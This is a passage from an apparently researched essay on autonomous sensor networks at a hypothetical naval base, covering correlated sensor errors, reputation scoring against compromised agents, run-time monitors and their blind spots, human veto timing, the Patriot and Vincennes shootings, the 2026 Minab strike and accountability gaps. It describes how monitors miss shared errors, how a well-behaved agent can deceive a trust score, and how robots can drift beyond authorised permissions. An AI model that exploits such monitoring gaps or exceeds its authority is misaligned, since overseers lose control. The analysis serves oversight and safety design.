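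The effective number of votes is a good warning against large panels, but it can make a small one look safer than it is. The three harbour sensors, with ρ at 0.19, also count as about 2.2 votes. That is a loss of less than one vote, but the correlation makes a unanimous mistake 80 times as likely.

### Whether different designs help

The closest evidence to the base's sensors is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested several object detectors on pictures from a driving simulator. A single detector got about 19 per cent of objects wrong, including misses and false detections. When the same detector used five cameras, it was wrong about 10 per cent of objects in all five views. Five different detectors given the same picture were all wrong about only 4 per cent. Two different detectors did as well as one detector with five cameras,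 though the comparison slightly disadvantaged the side cameras because the researchers scored them on what the centre camera could see.

No voting method can correct the result when every detector is wrong, so how the detectors differed also mattered. Two detectors from the widely used YOLO family were both wrong on about 15 per cent of objects, while the figure for the best pair of unrelated designs was 7 per cent.

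Buying from different makers may help the base only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues paired language models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models, and rose slightly with another. How accurate each model was mattered about as much as how different they were. Better models may also be more alike in their mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate.

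Products with different names can also share a part. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system for spotting AI-generated images in which three of the five scores came from versions of one detector. All three versions selected image patches with the same step, so when that step failed, none of them gave a score.

Sensors that use different physical principles, such as radar and heat, give better protection, though *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that this can reduce common causes of failure without removing them. At some hours a drone is about as warm as the buildings behind it, and every thermal camera on the base, regardless of manufacturer, has trouble seeing it. A radar doesn't have that problem, but it may share a clock or a map with the cameras. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy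 by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. For the base, that means asking which sensors still work in fog, at dusk or with a wrong clock.

### Reputation scores

A network can also estimate how trustworthy each source is. In Hallyburton and Pajic's method, each agent sends a central computer the objects it is tracking and an estimate of the area it can see. The computer merges these reports into one picture. An agent gains trust when it reports an object that trusted agents also report, and loses trust when it misses an object in its view or reports one that others should see but don't. Without the estimate of its view, a camera behind a warehouse would lose trust for missing boats it could not have seen.

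The computer keeps two running totals for each agent, α for evidence in its favour and β for evidence against it, and the average trust is α / (α + β). A camera with α = 18 and β = 2 has a trust of 0.90. Three clear contradictions raise β to 5 and lower the camera's trust to 18 / 23, or 0.78. Designers can make trust easier to lose than to gain by giving bad evidence more weight. If each contradiction counts three times, the camera's trust drops to 18 / 29, or 0.62. Reports from less trusted agents change the merged picture less, and the computer flags objects with low trust.

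Hallyburton and Pajic tested this on simulated road junctions, each with four agents. When an attacker made one agent report objects that weren't there, the method removed 94 per cent of the error the attack had added to the merged picture. With two of the four agents compromised, it removed 76 per cent on average. In a third test, the attacker hid two real objects from one agent. Other agents could see the objects, so the merged picture hardly changed, and the method still identified the compromised agent. So a network can be more reliable than one of its members, provided their views overlap and most of the trusted agents are uncompromised.

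The score is weak because it uses agreement as a substitute for truth. Suppose two cameras with the same software mistake sun glare for a boat, while the radar correctly detects empty water. If all three start out equally trusted, two reports support the false boat and one contradicts it, so trust in the boat settles near 0.67. The method then credits each camera with 0.67 and the radar with 0.33. The radar loses the most trust even though it was right, and it will have less influence the next time the cameras make the same mistake.

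A long record of good behaviour also makes a compromised agent harder to catch. Ten contradictions would lower trust in a new sensor with α = 9 and β = 1 from 0.90 to 0.45, but trust in a long-serving one with α = 180 and β = 20 would only drop to 0.86. The designers let old evidence fade, which helps, but it also lets a distrusted agent recover by waiting. No score based on past behaviour can prevent the first deception by an agent that has behaved well. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that attackers who coordinate could defeat their method, and that it doesn't work where only one agent can see an object, which would be common at the edges of a harbour.

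Other recent results on resilient fusion are more modest. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) tested ways to combine a visible-light detector and an infrared detector on aerial images. Every method got worse as the researchers corrupted more of the labels from one detector at a time, though the paper's own method lost the least. When the detectors didn't contradict each other, no method did meaningfully better than the infrared detector alone. In *FailBench* (2026), AI models judged whether robots had completed their tasks. A vote of the best three models scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, even though most of the models' errors didn't overlap, which should favour voting.

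### Other ways the whole can fail

Sensors that pass their tests can later meet conditions unlike those in the tests. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same detector on several collections of thermal images and tried each version on the others. On one collection, 3 per cent of detections were false when the detector had trained on similar images, but 76 per cent were false when it had trained on a different collection. Even the best detectors missed more than 40 per cent of drones. One detector missed 12 per cent of drones against a background of water and 68 per cent against an urban background. These figures are for single frames, and tracking software could recover some of the missed drones. Still, operators shouldn't assume that a camera that works well facing the sea will work as well facing a town.

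Corrupted data can mislead a network without any sensor appearing faulty. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives calibration as an example. If a storm shifts a camera's mast, its pictures look normal and it still recognises boats, but it reports them in the wrong place. The central module may then fail to match them with the radar's reports and show two boats where there is one. Deliberately false data is harder to deal with because someone has chosen it to look plausible, and a scene that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other copies.

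A software update that improves one part can make the network worse. Suppose the base's camera understated its confidence, so that its reports at 60 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time, and the central module learned to correct for this. An update then fixes the camera, so that those reports are right 60 per cent of the time, but the module still treats them as 80 per cent likely to be right. The network now overrates the camera's reports, even though the camera has improved on every test.

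Shared software can also put many machines out of action at once. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays an account from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle in May 2025 because they hadn't followed their instructions. Stopping was probably the safe response, but it would have helped an attacker. A promotional account in Seapower (2026) recommends Lattice for harbour defence and presents it as an advantage that one core handles both airborne drones and undersea sensors. A base that adopted it would get a single picture of air and sea, but one software failure could affect both.

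A network can fail even when each of its parts works as designed. Suppose a camera reports a possible swimmer, and the central module responds by lowering the radar's detection threshold in that spot. The radar then picks up a wave it would otherwise have ignored, and the module counts this as confirmation. But the radar reported the wave only because of the camera's report, so the module should give it much less weight than an independent detection.

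Vehicles can interfere with each other more directly. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one company's drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a rival company's boat hit it and went over its deck (The Japan Times, 2025). Testing either boat alone could not have shown how it would behave around the other.

People are part of the network too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to Air Force Times (2025), the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks, as had the system for identifying friendly aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that identification data sometimes failed to match the shared air picture. The crew wrongly believed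 that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Some parts were faulty, so the failure didn't arise only from how the parts worked together. But the investigation, as summarised in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blamed a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group. The cruiser had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time at sea apart from the carrier whose aircraft it had to identify.

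### What testing can show

Simulation is the easiest way to look for rare failures, but random trials are inefficient because most are uneventful. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) search more deliberately in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*. Their software generates many scenarios, scores them, and uses the most informative to generate the next batch. Repeating this moves the search towards the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, where a small change in the scene makes the system fail. They tried the method on a self-driving car. For the base, the search could vary fog, traffic and sensor faults together until the network made a wrong recommendation.

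A simulated failure proves that the software can fail in that way, but a run without failures is much weaker evidence that the software is reliable. If the simulator renders sun glare unrealistically, it won't reveal that real glare causes errors in all the cameras. The results from Hallyburton and Pajic and from Nagao and Machida both come from CARLA, a road traffic simulator, so their percentages may not hold at sea.

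Field trials include the real glare, but most count only how often each sensor is wrong, and the base needs to know how often all three are wrong together. If all three wrongly flag the same 1 per cent of harmless boats, a trial with 300 harmless boats should produce about three joint errors, so a base could discover the problem within weeks. It is much harder to prove that the sensors fail together as rarely as they would if their errors were independent. Since n trials without an error show a rate below about 3/n, confirming a rate below one joint error in 8,000 would take about 24,000 harmless boats without a joint error. The boats would also have to come in varied weather, because sightings on clear nights do not show how the sensors perform in fog.

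Formal checks prove that a system obeys a rule in every state its mathematical model allows. Litton and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that must turn red after yellow. At the base, a formal check might prove that no sequence of messages can launch an interceptor without the supervisor's approval, even if messages arrive late or twice. That proof would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the camera's label was right, because nobody can write down in advance everything a camera might see.

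Run-time monitors check the network while it operates. Litton and colleagues propose training one on the correct and incorrect behaviour that their search finds, so that it can warn of a failure as it develops. Gorbett and colleagues use a simpler check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They give two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. At the base, a monitor might test the models separately on whether a boat is getting closer and whether it is moving away. But the monitor detects nothing when both models consistently give the wrong answer. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37 per cent of what two models agreed on was false, but the check could prove only that at least 11 per cent was false.

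They also trained a detector to find the remaining shared errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64 to 66 per cent on unfamiliar kinds. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either. Monitors that learn from examples are thus likely to be weakest in the conditions that also cause sensor errors. An automatic safeguard that acts on a monitor's warnings has the same limits.

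### Whose record should set the level

The permitted level of autonomy should depend on the track record of everything an action relies on. A patrol drone choosing its own route over empty water relies mainly on its own sensors, and a mistake would do little harm, so the drone's own record is enough. An interceptor launch relies on several sensors, the central module, the radio or cable between them, and the interceptor, so the base needs a record of the whole chain on the same kind of mission. An excellent record for one part shouldn't raise the chain's permitted autonomy, but a bad one should be able to lower it.

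| Function at the base | Whose record sets the level | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a route over empty water | The single vehicle | Its own errors, or unfamiliar weather |
| Move among other vehicles | All the vehicles sharing the area | A new type of vehicle, or an update to any of them |
| Adjust sensor thresholds | The central module and the sensors together | A rise in alerts that a person finds to be false |
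| Launch an interceptor at an uncrewed drone | The whole chain, in similar conditions | Loss of an independent kind of sensor, or an update to shared software |

The last row needs a rule for counting sensors. If the base requires two independent sources before the central module may propose a launch, two thermal cameras with the same model should count as one. When fog blinds both cameras, only the radar is left, and the module should stop proposing launches and only report what it has detected. If a single camera malfunctions, the base can remove it without lowering any other agent's level, but only after checking that the remaining sensors still cover the same conditions.

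Nobody can test every combination of sensors, since the base's 24 fixed sensors form 276 pairs and SAPIENT exists so that buyers can swap them freely. Testing by type is more realistic. Five types of sensor make only ten pairs, and Nagao and Machida found that results for pairs were a useful guide to choosing sets of three. Testing pairs won't find every problem, so the combination that the base uses would still need its own trial. If swapping a sensor means repeating that trial, free swapping is less useful than it seems, at least for the part of the network that can launch something.

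## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong action in time

A network that has passed its trials will still sometimes choose the wrong target, and somebody then has to stop it. The ways to do this range from limits set days before a mission to safeguards that act in the mission's last second.

### The means of intervention

Operating limits are the first safeguard. If the naval base's interceptors may not leave the fenced area, no later error should send one over the town. These limits work without a radio link or quick human reactions, but they depend on the machine having its correct position, and a false satellite-navigation signal can give it the wrong one. They also protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. For example, a hobbyist's drone that strays inside the fence may meet every condition for an attack.

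An approval step makes the machine wait until a person agrees. The person needs time and some evidence beyond the machine's own label. If nobody answers, the machine does not act, which protects a fisherman mistaken for an attacker but leaves the sailors sleeping near the fuel store at risk if the attack is real. Approval often fails through habit. After 200 correct proposals, a guard reasonably expects the next one to be correct and will probably check it less carefully.

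With a veto window, the action goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor must notice the announcement, recognise the error and get a command to the machine before the window closes. Suppose a supervisor notices 90 per cent of wrong actions, recognises 70 per cent of those as wrong, and gets the command through in time for 95 per cent of those recognised. The veto then stops 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent, of wrong actions. A perfect radio link would raise that only to 63 per cent, because most of the missed errors are ones the supervisor notices but doesn't recognise as wrong.

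A supervisor can recall or abort an action that has already begun only if the communication link works and the action can still be undone. A patrol boat can turn back at almost any point, but an interceptor can't when it is a second from impact. In Visser's hypothetical air strike, the pilots can abort until they release their missiles, and then fly home without further contact with headquarters.

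When its link fails, a vehicle follows instructions it already carries, usually to return home, wait, land or continue. Returning home requires working navigation, and it would let an attacker clear the base's patrol drones from the sky with a jammer. The right choice also depends on the mission. Agrawal and colleagues describe rescue drones that normally fly back to their launch point when the battery runs low. In a man-overboard case that came out of discussions with the US Navy, a drone that can float would instead land on the water and serve as a beacon if it had found someone and no other help was nearby.

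The delay before a vehicle reacts to a lost link also matters. A boat moving at 10 metres per second that waits 30 seconds to confirm the link is lost travels 300 metres with nobody able to stop it. If it reacts at once, every brief dropout interrupts the patrol.

Automatic safeguards are the last resort. A monitor checks the machine's behaviour and, when it detects a fault, switches the machine to a simple action such as stopping or hovering. The monitor can react much faster than a person, but it must not depend on the part that has failed, and it has to act early. If a boat moving at 10 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop and the monitor needs 2 seconds to detect a fault, the boat travels 20 metres before it starts to stop, so detection must begin at least 60 metres before any line the boat may not cross.

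Predictive monitors could switch to the simple behaviour earlier, but training one takes many examples of failure. Litton and colleagues, who propose these monitors, cite a study of a test water-treatment plant in which researchers had to insert more than 500 faults into the software to train an accurate one. The simple behaviour can also be dangerous, since a boat that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision.

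### The time budget at the naval base

Suppose a radar detects a drone 3 km from the fuel store, closing at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 3,000 / 50 = 60 seconds. If the network needs 10 seconds to build a track, messages take 5 and the interceptor's flight takes 25, that leaves 20 seconds for a person to decide. If six drones arrive together and the supervisor considers them one at a time, each decision gets about 3 seconds.

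| Detected at | Speed | Time to arrival | Left for a person | For each of six drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 50 m/s | 40 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 3 km | 75 m/s | 40 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 s | 20 s | 3.3 s |
| 4 km | 50 m/s | 80 s | 40 s | 6.7 s |
| 3 km | 30 m/s | 100 s | 60 s | 10 s |

The machines need about 40 seconds regardless of the warning time, so a small change in warning time makes a large difference to how long the supervisor has. Detecting the drone a third farther out doubles the supervisor's time, while a drone that flies 50% faster leaves none. The table also overstates the time available. The base would want to hit the drone before it was above the fuel tanks, and hitting it 250 metres short of them takes away 5 seconds. If the supervisor takes another 5 seconds to turn away from the unlit boat and notice the alert, only 10 of the 20 seconds remain.

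Better radar would give the supervisor more time, and so would separating the launch from the strike. The base could launch interceptors as soon as a track appears and let the supervisor decide while they fly. The supervisor could then use most of the 25-second flight to decide, which would give them roughly 40 seconds instead of 20. This requires interceptors that can wait in the air and land again, and a link that survives jamming. The supervisor could also judge all six drones as one wave and spend the full 20 seconds on that one decision, but would probably miss a hobbyist's drone among them.

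The boat is much easier. At 5 metres per second, it takes five minutes to cover 1.5 km. Even at 15 metres per second it takes 100 seconds, which is enough time to look at the deck and shout a warning.

### The Patriot shootings

The best-documented failures of supervision occurred in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot missile system twice shot down allied aircraft. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can mistake far more objects for missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and he led the Army's study of operator performance after the shootings.

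Patriot first shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as a missile that homes in on radars. To allow a second look before any launch, commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Days later, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that crews prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

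The commanders had in effect added an approval step, but the command that gave approval sounded like an order to get ready. An approval command should have no other use. The crew could also have aborted the interceptor in flight, but an abort command is of little use to a crew that believes the shot is right. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

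A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged enemy missiles only nine times, amid some 41,000 allied flights. Software that wrongly flagged just one flight in 10,000 would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The task force called for more operator involvement and control. It also blamed a poor system for identifying friendly aircraft and weak links between units, so inattentive supervision explains only part of what happened. The task force said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

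Training was also part of the problem. Hawley says the Army cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's reputation was high. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air. A decade later the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still considered Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

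But he doesn't want a person to approve every shot, because operators who trust the system too little can be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That ended the friendly fire, but missile attacks often leave no time to ask for permission, so it was lucky that no more missiles came.

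### USS Vincennes

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. O'Connor (2026) says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

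A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because a person did approve the shot. Software that compares an order to fire against the data and raises an alert when they conflict might have helped. At the base, the central module could hold a launch for two seconds and display "target is climbing and moving away". This check could cause delay when the data are wrong, so the supervisor would need a way to override it.

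Neither Patriot nor Vincennes can show whether people or machines make more mistakes, since nobody investigates the quiet nights as thoroughly.

### Who relies on machine advice

The Patriot crews relied on software when they should have doubted it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser, described to some participants as more competent and to others as less competent.

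People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge feel they understand AI but don't yet know how it fails. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

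The sample is large and the task resembles what a junior guard might do, but the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no base to protect. The study also compared people who already differed in background and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that a short course causes over-reliance. It is still a reason to test guards after such a course instead of assuming the course made them more careful. Hawley recommends hands-on practice with hard cases, so that crews learn when the system can be wrong.

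### The 2026 debate over AI-assisted targeting

In 2026 the argument about over-reliance moved from air defence to the planning of air strikes. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they had used the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. People still approved the strikes, so Maven was used for decision support and not as an autonomous weapon.

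That first day, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. The school building had once been part of the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the investigation said officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

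US forces used AI widely in the campaign, and several reports based on officials' accounts agree that outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school. No public evidence shows that AI proposed the school as a target or introduced the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had probably come from a target list compiled over decades, which human reviewers would have checked again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the mistake, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But this account relies largely on how such strikes usually work, and it was published before the investigation had finished.

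The main allegation against AI in the strike on an Iranian school is that people expected it to check the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The summary appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the findings it describes. According to the summary, the officials listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, and some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence about the site. The other causes included old satellite images and cuts that had reduced the regional command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

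Palantir, which makes Maven, said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed. This shows that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had a right to rely on one in February.

The other allegation is about speed. A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long each was reviewed, because many people work in parallel and planners prepare some targets long beforehand. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues more carefully that AI sped up the use of the faulty intelligence and left fewer chances to verify it, but didn't necessarily create it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) links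 Minab to earlier US errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The two explanations are compatible, because an institution that already fails to correct its data will make more mistakes if it strikes faster.

Witnesses told members of Congress in Washington on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026) summarises the press report as concluding that what matters is whether the person deciding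 has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

Minab suggests that information can matter more than time. The school was a fixed site, and the analyst's correction was about seven years old. Reviewers who saw only the old record could have spent an hour on it and still approved the strike. Steven Feldstein, a witness on the commission's list, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Patriot task force two decades earlier, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Both are probably right, but Lewis's point applies even when there is plenty of time.

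### When a veto is real

Whether a supervisor's veto is real or nominal control depends on how much it changes the outcome when the machine is wrong. The US directive requires that operators be able to end an engagement in time, and the ICRC makes a similar demand. Applying either requirement means distinguishing real control from nominal control. Hawley says that in practice "positive human control" of air defences has often meant little more than somebody sitting at the console.

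The most direct test is to use simulated weapons and stage the same mixture of real attacks and harmless intrusions twice, once with the veto working and once with it secretly disconnected. If as many harmless drones are shot down both times, the veto is not preventing wrong launches. A simulator trial with planted errors, like the one proposed for staffing, would also show whether guards can tell wrong launches from right ones. Guards who stop 80 of 100 wrong launches and 10 of 100 right ones can clearly tell them apart. If they stop only 12 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, they are doing little better than chance.

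Testers could check whether guards use their own information by showing some of them a picture of a fishing boat labelled "attack craft" and others the same picture labelled "fishing boat". If the decisions follow the label, the guards aren't checking the picture. Guards who pass this test could still decide wrongly if the picture were years old, so testers should also plant a correction in one part of the network, such as a note that a boat belongs to the harbour master, and see whether it reaches the supervisor before the decision.

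A supervisor's authority to stop an action is harder to measure. Supervisors who expect to be punished for a mistaken veto, but not for following the machine's advice, will seldom use the veto. An inspector could check what happened to supervisors after mistaken vetoes, and ask supervisors in confidence whether they would stop a launch they doubted.

Timing tests should run from the first alert until the machine has stopped, with other work going on and the radio links degraded. They should report the slowest responses as well as the average, because a guard who usually takes 4 seconds but sometimes takes 30 will sometimes act too late. If guards reliably need 5 seconds to judge each drone, they can judge four in the 20 seconds the base has. In an attack by six, a guard can't judge the last two individually, so the base needs to set tighter operating limits for that case before the shift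 begins.

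## Who answers for what the network does

When nobody stops a wrong action in time, someone has to explain it, pay for the damage and keep it from happening again. Suppose that on a foggy night at the hypothetical naval base, a thermal camera misidentifies an unlit fishing boat as an attack craft. The central module assigns an uncrewed patrol boat to block its way and gives the supervisor 20 seconds to veto. The supervisor is watching a drone over the fuel store and does not respond in time. The patrol boat hits the fishing boat and the fisherman drowns, though nobody fired a weapon or meant to hurt anyone.

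### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried for two decades that nobody could fairly take the blame for a death like this. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does.
2. This is fair only if the manufacturer or operator can predict and control the machine.
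3. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fairly take the blame.
5. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons and reached the opposite practical conclusion. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises his argument that war is morally acceptable only if some human can justly answer for the killing. In his view, if no human can, and the machine isn't a moral agent, armed forces should not use it.

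The weak step in the argument is from unpredictable behaviour to blamelessness. The base's engineers can't say which boat the camera will mislabel, but they can know that it gets about 6 in 20 wrong in fog. Anyone who lets patrol boats act on that label in fog is taking a known risk, much like a driver with bad brakes who can't say which pedestrian is in danger. The argument is stronger for machines that keep learning in use.

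"Responsibility" also covers several things, and Haklidir cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who divide gaps in it into four kinds. There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the collision, a moral accountability gap if nobody involved can explain their part in it to the family, and a public accountability gap if officials can't explain it to the public. There is an active responsibility gap if, before the collision, nobody thought it was their job to check how the camera performed in fog. Better records and clearer duties can narrow the last three gaps even when nobody deserves punishment.

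### Commanders, states and developers

The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that a responsible chain of human command must remain, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. This leaves open which human should be held accountable.

The commander who put the network into use is the obvious person to hold responsible. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This applies only if somebody under their command has committed a crime, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a machine can carry out an attack but can't form criminal intent. Commanders may also authorise an attack long before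 it happens, and can then deny knowing what the system would do. The paper leaves open the possibility of convicting them, but considers the case hard to make.

The Rome Statute probably doesn't apply to the fisherman's death, since an unintended collision isn't a war crime. But the navy, which defines fault much more broadly, can still hold the commander responsible. After a 2017 collision killed seven sailors on the destroyer Fitzgerald, the US Navy relieved the captain of command, although he had been in his cabin at the time. By that standard, the base's commander would have to explain why the network could send out boats in fog based on a camera's label, and why one person had to watch everything. These questions are fair because the commander had time to consider both issues before the shift, but they would be unfair if headquarters set the staffing or the supplier hid the error rate.

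A state can't avoid responsibility by blaming its machines. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treat the conduct of any state organ as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that it therefore makes no difference who or what carried out a military cyber command's operation. The same is true of a navy. But the fisherman's government would also have to show that the state had broken an international obligation, and the state could reply that it had made a reasonable mistake.

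The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would answer for harm done by autonomous weapons because, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), no individual acts with the necessary intent. War torts would help the victims of an armed network, but perhaps not the fisherman, because the patrol boat used no weapon. National law might serve his family better. If the base were American, they could try the Public Vessels Act of 1925, which allows claims against the government for damage by its vessels. A payment from the treasury would compensate them, but it wouldn't force anyone to fix how the base uses the camera.

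Developers should answer for defects, but a wrong label isn't always a defect. If the camera's maker told the navy about the errors in fog, the camera performed as described. The case against the maker would be much stronger if it had disclosed only the clear-weather figure, or if a careless update had made the camera worse. Even then, US law protects military contractors from many claims about design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software and AI, but Haklidir objects that the directive's concept of a defect suits a single malfunction better than a series of small errors that add up.

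So there would usually be plenty of people to question about what happened to the fisherman. A culpability gap appears only if the supplier was honest, the commander staffed the base sensibly and set careful limits, and the camera still failed in a way that no reasonable test would have found. In that case nobody deserves punishment, but the state should still pay compensation, because the state, not the fisherman, chose to run the network.

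### What a network adds

Authority can change as machines pass tasks to each other. Haklidir describes a patient who agrees to "daily care assistance" from one robot and, hours later, is about to get medication from a third robot. Each robot may interpret the permission slightly differently, and circumstances change in the meantime. Robots further down the chain may not receive the conditions and preferences that came with the original consent.

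Haklidir proposes a measure of this drift:

scope creep = 1 − (actions still permitted that the person originally authorised / all actions now permitted)

Suppose the supervisor at the base authorises "inspect contacts in the harbour". The central module passes this to one boat as "keep contacts away from the harbour mouth", and that boat instructs a second boat to block the way. If the second boat's instructions permit eight kinds of action, only six of which the supervisor authorised, then scope creep, the share of permitted actions that were not authorised, is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. To limit scope creep, Haklidir would attach the permitted actions, places, times and exclusions to each permission, and forbid a machine to pass the permission on unless the supervisor had allowed that.

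This is an untested concept, and it would catch only some failures. If the supervisor had authorised boats to block attack craft, scope creep in the fisherman's case would be zero, because every machine stayed within its authority and the error was in the label. An investigator therefore has to trace both the permissions from the supervisor down to the boat and the evidence from the camera up to the supervisor.

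Responsibility for a fault is harder to assign when the parts come from several suppliers. Suppose a camera mislabels an object in fog and a software module, relying on that label, misdirects an uncrewed boat. The camera's maker can show that it disclosed the camera's errors in fog, the module's maker that its software weighted the label as specified, and the boat's maker that the boat went where the module sent it. All three can be right, because the fault lay in combining the parts without a rule for fog. No one is answerable for that fault unless a company or official had agreed to answer for the combined system.

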